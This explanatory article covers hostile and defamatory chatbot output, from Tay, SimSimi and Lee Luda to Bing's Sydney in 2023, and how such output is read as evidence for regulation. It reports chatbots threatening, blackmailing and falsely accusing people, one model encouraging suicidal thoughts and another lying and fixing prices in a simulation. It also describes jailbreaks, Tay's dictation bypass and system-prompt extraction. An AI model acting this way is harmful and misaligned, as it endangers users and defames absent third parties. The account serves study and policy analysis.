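# Threatening and defamatory statements by deployed chatbots, and their use as evidence for regulation

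## How chatbots produce hostile statements, and how people read them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the best-known chatbots have run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots are mostly friendly and polite, as their makers intend. But in February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened several of its first users, and since then other deployed chatbots (those open to the public) have told a student to die and accused named people of crimes they had not committed. Families have sued over conversations that they believe pushed a relative towards suicide.

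Hostile output is a statement by a chatbot that insults a person, threatens them or urges harm to them. Defamatory output is a false factual statement that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company. Lawyers, researchers and legislators now use both as evidence, and what a statement is evidence of depends a good deal on how the chatbot produced it.

### How a chatbot writes a reply

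A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wₙ, it computes the probability of each possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this loop produces a whole reply. Because the draw is partly random, the same conversation can produce a different reply on a second run.

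A language model learns to predict text by training on books, news articles, computer code and web forums. Predicting such text well requires more than a knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. To continue a forum thread, it has to imitate the people arguing in it, including their anger.

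A model at this stage will continue any text. The simplest way to turn it into a chatbot is to give it a script in which a user talks to a helpful assistant, and have it fill in the assistant's lines. One early version began the script with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved well. Each time the user writes something, the software adds the message to the script and the model processes the whole script again, including its own earlier lines. The conversation therefore becomes part of the instructions, and a few angry exchanges make further angry replies more likely.

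The operator of a commercial chatbot gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user usually does not see. The developer also fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples or on ratings of its answers, so that helpful and polite replies become more probable and harmful ones less probable.

The result is a persona, the character a model takes on in a conversation, with its own tone and apparent motives. The polite assistant is the default persona, but fine-tuning does not erase the others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The activity varied mainly with how close the character was to the assistant, and fantastical characters were far from it. The researchers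 then used this measure to track each model through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, even though the simulated users were not trying to break the safeguards. In one such conversation, with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

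Models tended to give harmful answers more often when they were farther from the assistant persona (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance was not harmful in itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. They used simulated users and fairly small models, so their results don't establish how large the effect is in the leading commercial chatbots.

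### A threat with no settled intention

Suppose a user has spent an hour accusing a chatbot of hiding something, and the chatbot's replies have grown defensive. In human writing, a threat is a plausible next line in such a quarrel. If the quarrel is about shutting the chatbot down, the model can draw on fiction about computers that attack people to save themselves, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* or the *Terminator* films. It can write the threat without wanting anything. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play, and compare the chatbot to an improvising actor who has not settled on a character in advance.

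They illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object will answer yes or no quite consistently, then name an object at the end. If that last answer is regenerated, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had not chosen one at the start. Similarly, if a chatbot makes a threat and the reply is regenerated, the next version may be an apology.

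Chatbots' confessions of sinister plans also deserve suspicion. Researchers began a passage of private reasoning for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's chatbot model, with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips", the stock example of a runaway AI's goal. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that training gave the model any such aim. The answer more likely came from writing about dangerous AI in the training text.

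Researchers have not settled whether anything with its own goals lies behind a chatbot's persona. Shanahan and colleagues hold that it is role-play "all the way down", but their argument concerns models before fine-tuning, and they say it is unclear how well it applies afterwards. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from a model with alien aims that wears the assistant as a mask to a neutral engine that runs the character as a computer runs a simulation. The simplest version of the neutral view has difficulty explaining one of their results. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user's* message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads", the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the same model before fine-tuning produced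 the two outcomes about equally often. This falls well short of showing a hidden agent, but it does show the assistant's preferences affecting text written as the user.

The absence of a settled intention is also less reassuring when a model has tools. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it, for example, search the web, send an email or publish a page. It uses them by writing commands that other software carries out, so the process that continues a quarrel with a threat can also continue it with a command. The harm can be real even if the model is role-playing, as when someone loses money to a model playing a swindler. Yet a threat alone is not enough to predict whether the model would act on it, because the character it is playing may be bluffing. Fine-tuning might also suppress threatening language without preventing harmful actions, or the reverse. In a simulated business,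 Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations without making threats. Finding out what a model would do requires testing it with real or simulated tools, and researchers have run several such tests on hostile personas.

### Four kinds of output

| Output | What it is | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Abuse or contempt for a person or group | The user; a third party or a whole group, if the text is public |
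| Threat | A statement that the chatbot, or someone else, will harm a person | The user, through fear; a third party, if the system has tools or a reader acts on the threat |
| Encouragement of harm | Urging, praise or advice that favours self-harm or violence | The user; anyone the user attacks |
| False accusation | A false claim that an identifiable person or company did wrong | The accused, who is usually absent from the conversation; members of the public who rely on the claim |

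Encouragement from a chatbot causes harm by influencing the reader, so any dispute over it is about what the reader did next and whether they would have done it anyway. A false accusation works differently, and can appear without a hostile persona, even in a polite answer to a polite question.

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot can come to state a falsehood. It may make something up. It may repeat an error or an outdated fact from its training, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final names France as champions. Or it may be playing a deceitful character. Regenerating the answer helps to tell these apart, because an invention changes from run to run while a stored error keeps coming back. A role-played lie may also be stable, but asking the same question in a different context tends to expose it. The difference matters to somebody whom a chatbot has called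 a criminal, because an invented accusation may have appeared only once, to one user, while a stored error will probably reach most people who ask.

### Why people see motives

People read motives into programs long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that answered typed sentences like a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and rearranged the sentence around them. Given "It seems that you hate me", one rule found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and produced "What makes you think I hate you". The reply sounds wounded, or perhaps shrewd, but the rule works the same way with any verb in place of "hate".

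Weizenbaum had his program imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant on purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has some aim. He wrote that this assumption is the speaker's own contribution to the conversation. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports that his secretary, trying the program, asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. Ten years later he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

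It is perhaps too harsh to call people delusional for seeing a mind in a chatbot. People attribute goals to animals and even moving shapes, and *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* describes how this helps them make sense of unfamiliar behaviour. The habit was especially reliable with language because, as *LLMorphism* (2026) points out, only humans produced open-ended, relevant sentences for most of history. Fluent replies stopped being a reliable sign of a mind once language models could produce them, but people still tend to treat them as one.

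*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 conversations between 115 people and chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and apparent understanding of the user's state of mind predicted how human the chatbot seemed, but competence did not. If that holds outside the laboratory, the friendliness that companies train into their products also makes a sudden threat seem to come from a person.

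There is only weak evidence that people blame a company less when its AI seems to have a mind, an effect that would matter for regulation. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told 101 people about an AI system that showed violent videos to a small child. When the story gave the AI a name, a hobby and the capacity for intentional decisions, its share of the blame rose from about 6% to 10%, and the company's fell from 29% to 23%. But these participants had to divide a fixed 100% of the blame. In another of Joo's experiments, where people could blame everyone as much as they liked, blame on the company did not fall. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, compared two accounts of dangerous advice from a medical chatbot, one of which made the AI the grammatical agent. Average blame among the 122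 students was nearly the same for both. Blame shifted away from the company only in a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI. In both papers, people blamed the company more than the AI.

### Product fault, provocation or warning shot

In public arguments over a hostile output, people tend to give three explanations, all of which appear in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, from February 2023. The explanations can be true together, since a safeguard that fails against a clever prompt is also a defect in the product, but they imply that different people have a duty to act.

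Microsoft treated Bing's behaviour as a product fault, and said the chatbot was prone to go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. A fault should appear in ordinary use, under conditions that engineers can reproduce, and become rarer after a repair. Logs of ordinary conversations and counts from before and after a repair would be evidence of this. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted in emotional conversations, which fits Microsoft's reading. Their repair also fits it, since keeping internal activity within the assistant's normal range in two of the models cut harmful answers to hostile prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. But their data complicate Microsoft's diagnosis, because where a model's activity fell depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on where it had been a turn earlier. Long sessions may be risky mainly because people write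 different things in them.

Others blame the user for provoking the chatbot. By early 2023 people were sharing "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, such as one for ChatGPT called "Do Anything Now". If provocation is the explanation, hostile output should follow prompts like these and almost never follow neutral ones. When Lu and colleagues told their models to adopt a harmful persona, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers to harmful questions were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. Testing this explanation in a single case requires the complete transcript, including any custom instructions, and then repeated runs with the provoking lines removed, so a screenshot of the last message is not enough. The word "provocation" is a problem for this explanation, because a user can steer a chatbot into a role unwittingly, and a distressed person who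 describes their distress has done nothing resembling an attack.

A warning shot is an early, limited failure that people take as a sign of worse to come unless something changes. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to Bing's chatbot, which was internally codenamed Sydney. He argued to TIME that nobody had programmed its threats, that nobody could set bounds on what such systems do, and that later systems would be better at manipulating people and making plans. Part of this still holds, since Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science". But no single transcript can establish Leahy's claim about future systems. That would take a record over several years, at more than one company, of failures that return after repairs and do more damage as chatbots acquire tools. If stronger models produced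 fewer hostile statements and caused less harm with them, that would be evidence against his claim.

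## Tay, SimSimi and other chatbots before 2023

Abusive chatbots are nearly as old as chatbots. By 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had written Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid person and constantly misinterpreted whoever was typing to it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes its comments as crude and often abusive. Colby had programmed Parry to provoke people, so the source of the abuse was clear. The source became harder to identify once companies built chatbots from text written by the public. Between 2012 and 2022 such chatbots insulted politicians, praised Hitler and, according to complaints in Brazil, sent users death threats. The usual explanation was that the chatbots were copying words users had taught them, mostly as a prank. This explains some of the cases well but hardly fits others.

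### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman for an audience of 18- to 24-year-olds. Its developers built it from public data and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with about 40 million users in China. Neff and Nagy report that both programs stored past conversations, searched them for situations like the current one, and used them to rank possible answers. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

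As a safeguard, Microsoft had prepared stock answers for Tay on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, but Tay refused to comment. The user then succeeded with "repeat after me", a game in which Tay posted whatever someone dictated. Apparently the safeguards covered questions about a subject but not dictation. In another game, Tay would circle a face in a photograph sent by a user and add a caption, and somebody sent a picture of Hitler.

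Word of Tay spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and its tweets got worse. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) collects examples, including one that Hitler was right and another that feminists "should all die and burn in hell". Most of the abuse targeted groups, but New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) records that Tay also harassed the game designer Zoë Quinn and the video game critic Anita Sarkeesian, whom Twitter users had already been harassing. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. A week later it switched Tay back on by accident during a test. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest", and went offline for good. No government or regulator seems to have taken action.

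Microsoft's explanation changed over the first few days. It first attributed the problem to Tay's learning, in a statement that Fortune (2016) printed: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then told eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On 25 March the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but admitted "a critical oversight" and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. The BBC's *Tay* pointed out that he did not explain what the vulnerability was.

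The missing explanation matters because dictation doesn't account for all the tweets. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Tay also answered an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais with a reply about Hitler, according to a history of the episode in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. BuzzFeed News and Rivas and colleagues both give the usual account, that Tay absorbed the trolls' phrases and began to reuse them unprompted. That is plausible, but neither had Tay's code or logs to confirm it, and the replies might equally have come from the public data Microsoft used before launch. Even the speed of the supposed learning is doubtful. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from finding humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times they print beside the two tweets are more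 than twelve hours apart.

Somebody with access to the system could have settled this by asking the pre-launch version of Tay the same questions, but outsiders could not. New America concluded from this that others could check Microsoft's training material for bias if the company, which had described it only as "public data", opened it to the public or to an outside organisation. Later campaigners would repeat this conclusion. Opening the material might also allow others to identify the people who had written it.

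### SimSimi

There is much less doubt that SimSimi got its words from users. The South Korean company ISMaker created it in 2002 as a chatbot for users to teach. When someone types a sentence SimSimi has no answer for, it prompts them for one and can then give that answer to other people. Its makers say in its App Store listing that tens of millions of people have taught it "every single word" of its replies.

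In early 2012 SimSimi became a craze in Thailand, where users taught it to swear and to insult politicians. Typing a politician's name often brought up an offensive remark. Two ministers intervened within weeks. According to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*, the technology minister, Anudith Nakornthap, warned that users who posted libellous SimSimi replies online would face prosecution even if the program had generated them, and he gave out a telephone number for reporting offenders. According to Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012), the culture minister said that officials had been asked to contact the developer about removing rude comments, and the developer reportedly agreed to remove them.

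Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate* reports that SimSimi's developers withdrew support for the Thai language under pressure from the Thai government. SimSimi then answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response", but anyone who asked about the prime minister in English still got insults. Later accounts that Thailand banned SimSimi are roughly right. The article itself uses the words "effectively banned", although the events it describes fall short of a formal ban.

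Fierce Network also asked who could have committed libel: the program, its developer, the company hosting the server, Apple and Google (whose stores supplied the app), or the user who had taught it the insult. Most criminal offences require intent, which is hard to attribute to a program. Anudith instead warned people who post SimSimi's replies where others can read them. They have chosen to publish the replies, and are no doubt easier to find than whoever taught them to SimSimi. But prosecuting people for sharing replies does not help someone whom SimSimi repeatedly insults in private chats.

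Private chats were the trouble in Ireland in 2017, when SimSimi became popular with teenagers. Typing in a real person's name could bring up threatening or sexual replies that other users had taught it, as The Journal (2017) explained. A pupil could therefore plant abuse under a classmate's name and leave it for the rest of the school to find, including the classmate. At the end of March the app stopped working in Ireland and answered every message with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". Anti-bullying campaigners complained that children in Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK could still use it, according to International Business Times' *What is SimSimi?*

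SimSimi, a chatbot app popular with children in Brazil, was suspended there in April 2018 after accusations that it had sent sexual language, bullying and even death threats. Its developer called the suspension inevitable and conceded that SimSimi had been doing significant social harm in the country. The suspension came six years after the Thai government had pressed a chatbot's maker into changing its product, and almost five years before Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened anyone. Chatbots could make threats and draw an official reaction without using a large language model.

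### Zo, Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft replaced Tay with Zo in December 2016 and tried to prevent similar incidents by blocking sensitive subjects. Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when the user's remark was friendly, but would talk about Christianity. The blocking was itself offensive, and it did not always work. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a reporter that the Qur'an was violent. The remark was aimed at a religion, not the user, and its source is unclear. No authority appears to have intervened, and Microsoft wound Zo down during 2019.

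Lee Luda (or Iruda) was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It gained more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, and in January 2021 it caused a scandal with racist and homophobic remarks and abuse of disabled people. Its maker, Scatter Lab, also ran apps that analysed people's private messages to give them dating advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained its model on about 9.4 billion of those messages, from 600,000 people, without removing names, telephone numbers or addresses. Luda replied by picking a message from a database of 100 million sent by women in their twenties.

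Luda repeated the words of people who had been writing to friends and partners, not playing a prank on a chatbot. They had no idea that it would send their messages to strangers. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reports that some of the replies contained names, addresses and bank account numbers, so Luda harmed the people it copied as well as the minorities it insulted.

Media reports about the chatbot Luda prompted South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to open an investigation on 12 January 2021. In April it ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages went into the model. The penalty was for the company's handling of data, not for Luda's speech. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that the company was fined for illegally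 using clients' personal information, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts eight violations of the data protection law. The apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission did not accept this as explicit consent to building a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also published 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with some people's first names still in them.

The scandal over Luda's statements helped bring about the investigation, so the case is easy to misreport as a fine for hate speech. The commission enforces a law on personal information, which covers messages taken without consent whether they are kind or cruel. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent for every message, Luda might have been just as abusive, but the company would have faced far less liability.

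Meta's BlenderBot 3, which the company opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, was closer to later chatbots because it ran on a large language model and could search the web. Within days it had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. When asked who was a terrorist, it named Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who has nothing to do with terrorism. The model could have picked up the stereotypes and the election claim online, where both were common, but the accusation against Schaake looks more like an invention. Meta, which had warned users that the chatbot might say untrue or offensive things, kept the demonstration running, and no regulator is known to have acted.

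### How far copying explains the abuse

The press largely accepted that Tay was the victim of a prank. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 news stories in Spanish and English. Of these, 40% held Twitter users responsible and 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" whom the trolls had harmed. Only 12% described the women and the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted as harmed. The sample is small, leans on outlets popular in Spain and, by the paper's own dates, starts in April 2016, after the first week of coverage. Still, it suggests that Microsoft's account of an attack spread widely.

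There was a reasonable case for that account, since people had organised on message boards and many of the worst tweets repeated what users had told Tay to say. XiaoIce, with similar technology and far more users, had caused no comparable scandal, which suggests that the users made the difference. But the comparison is imperfect because speech in China is more restricted, as New America notes, and that may have affected both what people typed and what Microsoft allowed XiaoIce to answer.

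Showing that a chatbot copied a remark requires finding the original. SimSimi and Luda reused stored sentences that people had written, and Tay's dictated tweets repeated the message just before them. Nobody has produced an original for Tay's answer about the Holocaust or Zo's remark about the Qur'an, and BlenderBot's accusation against Schaake probably never had one. By 2022, then, copying already failed to explain some outputs, and calling them copies was mostly a guess based on what had happened to Tay.

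Even when a chatbot certainly copied a user's words, the company had decided that its program would pass them on. Caroline Sinders, a designer and researcher quoted by New America, called it "a design flaw" if people can teach a chatbot racism. Microsoft also had plenty of warning. SimSimi had been in the news four years earlier, and NDTV recalled that Bot or Not?, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, went wrong after becoming popular on Reddit in 2014. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that everyone who gave Tay input shares responsibility for what it posted, but that only Microsoft has to account for it. That seems right, and Lee conceded much of it in his apology.

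The word "prank" also makes copied abuse sound milder than it may have been. A threat that a teenager in Ireland received from SimSimi might have been typed by a classmate who had that teenager in mind and meant it, whereas a language model's threat need not have any settled intention behind it.

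## Microsoft's Bing chat threatens its users, February 2023

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. By 17 February, when the company cut conversations to five questions each, the chatbot had threatened a student and a philosopher, linked a reporter to a murder and urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Unlike some of Tay's worst tweets, these statements were not dictated by users.

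### Complaints before the launch

Microsoft began testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020. In the summer of 2022, its partner OpenAI gave the company a new language model, an early version of GPT-4. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of Bing, describes the model as much more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sydney turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta talked about reporting it, Sydney replied "No one will listen to you or believe you" and "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them.

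Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, quotes another forum user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum seemed not to know what Sydney was and asked whether the problem involved Bing. On 19 February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

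It is unclear which model Gupta was using, since Microsoft says only that the tests in India began with "earlier models", so her post doesn't show that Microsoft knowingly launched a hostile chatbot. But the post was on Microsoft's website for eleven weeks before the launch, which matters for the company's later argument that only public use could have revealed the problem.

### Four conversations

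Microsoft (2023) presented the new Bing as "an AI copilot for the web". The chatbot's system prompt included an instruction not to disclose the name Sydney. On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, tricked the chatbot into revealing its system prompt, which Microsoft later confirmed was genuine. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got the same result and posted it on Twitter the next day.

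Five days later, after joking with friends about what AI systems thought of them, von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him. According to TIME, the chatbot listed accurate details from public sources, praised his talent and curiosity, and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Von Hagen's tweet about the exchange quoted a harsher line, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The technology analyst Ben Thompson reproduced the tweet in his newsletter, Stratechery.

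Von Hagen had tricked the chatbot before, but in a different conversation, and looking oneself up is an ordinary use of a search engine. The remark about a "potential threat" was therefore nearly unprovoked. The line about rules sounds more like the answer to a question about priorities, which the text of the tweet omits.

Thompson asked Bing about von Hagen too, and the chatbot called von Hagen friendly and intelligent and wrote that it would not seek revenge even if he harmed it. It wrote several paragraphs about revenge only after Thompson told it to pretend that its rules did not apply, and those paragraphs vanished before he could save them. Thompson had also typed the prompts from other people's strange exchanges, but could never reproduce the results. That is roughly what one would expect from a program that chooses its words partly at random, although Microsoft may also have changed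 the chatbot in the meantime. Either way, someone who asked von Hagen's question could easily have received a polite reply.

The most famous conversation took place on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes two hours with the chatbot, and his newspaper, the New York Times, printed the full transcript. In his first fourteen messages, Roose asked about the chatbot's name, rules and worries, and it replied cheerfully. In the fifteenth, he introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people repress. The chatbot said it might not have one. Roose asked it to try anyway and to be "as unfiltered as possible".

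The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive only after this prompting, and it first warned that "this is not the real me". Roose asked what destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self, and it listed hacking, propaganda and scams. When he asked for something more extreme, it began describing a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, but a safety filter deleted the message. When he kept pressing, the chatbot called him "pushy or manipulative" and told him to leave it alone. Roose had provoked all of these replies, and he admits in the column that he was testing the chatbot's limits.

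The declaration of love is harder to classify. Roose writes that it came "out of nowhere", and he hadn't asked for it, but he had already appealed to the chatbot "as a friend", apologised to it and asked whether they could be friends. When it asked whether he trusted and liked it, he answered "i trust you and i like you!" The chatbot then offered to tell him a secret and, more than forty messages into the conversation, told him that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) reads the conversation as improvisation on the user's cues.

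Improvisation explains the chatbot's declaration of love better than its persistence afterward. Roose said that he was happily married and tried to change the topic, first to films and then to programming languages. The chatbot kept returning to love, and told him that he and his wife did not love each other. An improviser who followed her partner's cues would have dropped the subject. Presumably the chatbot's own messages, which were much longer than Roose's and by now almost all about love, influenced its replies more than his did. It gave a sensible answer when he asked for help buying a rake, but two messages later it was professing love again. This persistence is better evidence of a fault than the dark fantasies, because Roose was trying to stop it.

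On 15 February the chatbot became hostile towards Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press (AP). According to the AP's report, carried by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, it complained about news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it called him "one of the most evil and worst people in history" and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. Allyn (2023), in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, reports that the abuse began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down.

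O'Brien's question was pointed but fair for a product that makes mistakes, and by these accounts he did not ask the chatbot to play a role or insult him. When the AP asked Bing about the incident the next day, the chatbot called it "extreme and unlikely". This denial is no more reliable than the accusation, since each conversation started without any record of earlier ones.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, had his conversation with the chatbot on 16 February. It told him "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then the message disappeared. Lazar adds in his lecture handout *Ethics for Generative Agents* (2023) that it invited him to join a kidnapping conspiracy and threatened to kill him. He posted a recording of his screen, but TIME quoted only the chatbot's words, so its readers could not tell from the article how far he had steered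 the chatbot.

That matters because users had plainly steered the chatbot in some of the other widely shared examples. The chatbot told a journalist at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. In *AI #1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the journalist had "clearly primed" it, and he advises against taking a chatbot's answer too seriously when somebody has explicitly asked how it feels.

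### Long sessions, fine-tuning and web search

Microsoft explained the hostility on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". According to the company, this happened because a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes reflects the tone of the person writing to it. Ribas repeated the point about long sessions six days later. Microsoft confirmed no other causes.

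Roose's transcript fits this explanation fairly well. The shadow self came up in his fifteenth message, the declaration of love came much later, and by the end nearly every reply closed with the same three questions. His friendly tone may also have drawn out the affection. But the AP found the chatbot defensive after only a handful of questions about its mistakes, and neither long sessions nor a tone copied from the user explains why it told a student who asked about himself that he was a threat. Thompson's attempts to keep the Sydney persona going fit Lu and colleagues' later finding about the influence of the user's latest message, because a question that triggered a web search tended to bring back the ordinary search assistant.

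Others blamed weak fine-tuning. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the AP that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output, and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to remove those guardrails. Lazar says fine-tuning, much of it driven by safety work, was the most important advance between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and cites Sydney as an example of how fine-tuning can fail.

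The comparison with ChatGPT is good evidence that a company could build a much less hostile chatbot in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about why Bing was hostile, because Bing also had a newer model, different instructions and access to the web. Microsoft has not confirmed that it removed anything, and it may have done less fine-tuning than OpenAI. Bing did have some safeguards. During Roose's conversation, a filter deleted three of its messages, but only after Bing had begun to display them. Such a filter does not stop the model from writing a threat, whereas fine-tuning might.

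Web search gave the chatbot access to news about itself, which earlier chatbots had mostly lacked. Ribas explains that a component called the Bing Orchestrator generates search queries from the conversation and passes the results to the language model, which uses them in its reply. Anything published about the user or Bing could therefore become part of the text that the model was continuing. This would explain how the chatbot connected von Hagen with the leak of its rules, and it did mention his tweets when Thompson asked about him. It also complained to O'Brien about press coverage. In Lazar's conversation, it proposed a "love triangle" with somebody called Kevin, apparently Kevin Roose, whose column had come out that day. If the chatbot was drawing on such coverage, each article about its hostility gave it more material for hostile replies.

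Microsoft has confirmed that search works like this, but not that it contributed to the threats. The company saw search results as a way to fix errors, and planned to quadruple the amount it sent to the model for some factual questions. Both views may be right, because the web gave the chatbot targets for its hostile replies, while a search for a practical answer, such as how to choose a rake, interrupted the persona.

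Narayanan also suspected the training text, which he thought probably included unfiltered arguments from forums such as Reddit and 4chan. Microsoft would not discuss the chatbot's training data, and it had never fully described Tay's. Roose says that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did not know why the chatbot had described dark desires or declared its love. The company confirmed some conditions under which the behaviour appeared but did not explain why the model could produce such a character.

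### Shorter conversations, and Copilot in 2024

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* justified the limit by saying that most people found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began saying that it preferred not to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

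Microsoft then gradually relaxed the limits. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports an increase to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day within a week. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* puts the limits at 10 and 120 on 8 March. The limit per conversation eventually reached 30 turns. The original cap would have ended Roose's conversation long before he mentioned Jung, but it would not necessarily have protected O'Brien or von Hagen.

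Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the disturbing exchanges were "literally a handful". By then a million people were testing the chatbot, and his statement doesn't tell us how often such exchanges happened. A handful of people had published their conversations, but if each tester had held one conversation and 1% of those were as long as Roose's, there would have been 10,000 long conversations, which only Microsoft could search for threats. The company seems never to have published a count of hostile replies from before or after the cap, so outsiders could not tell how well the cap worked.

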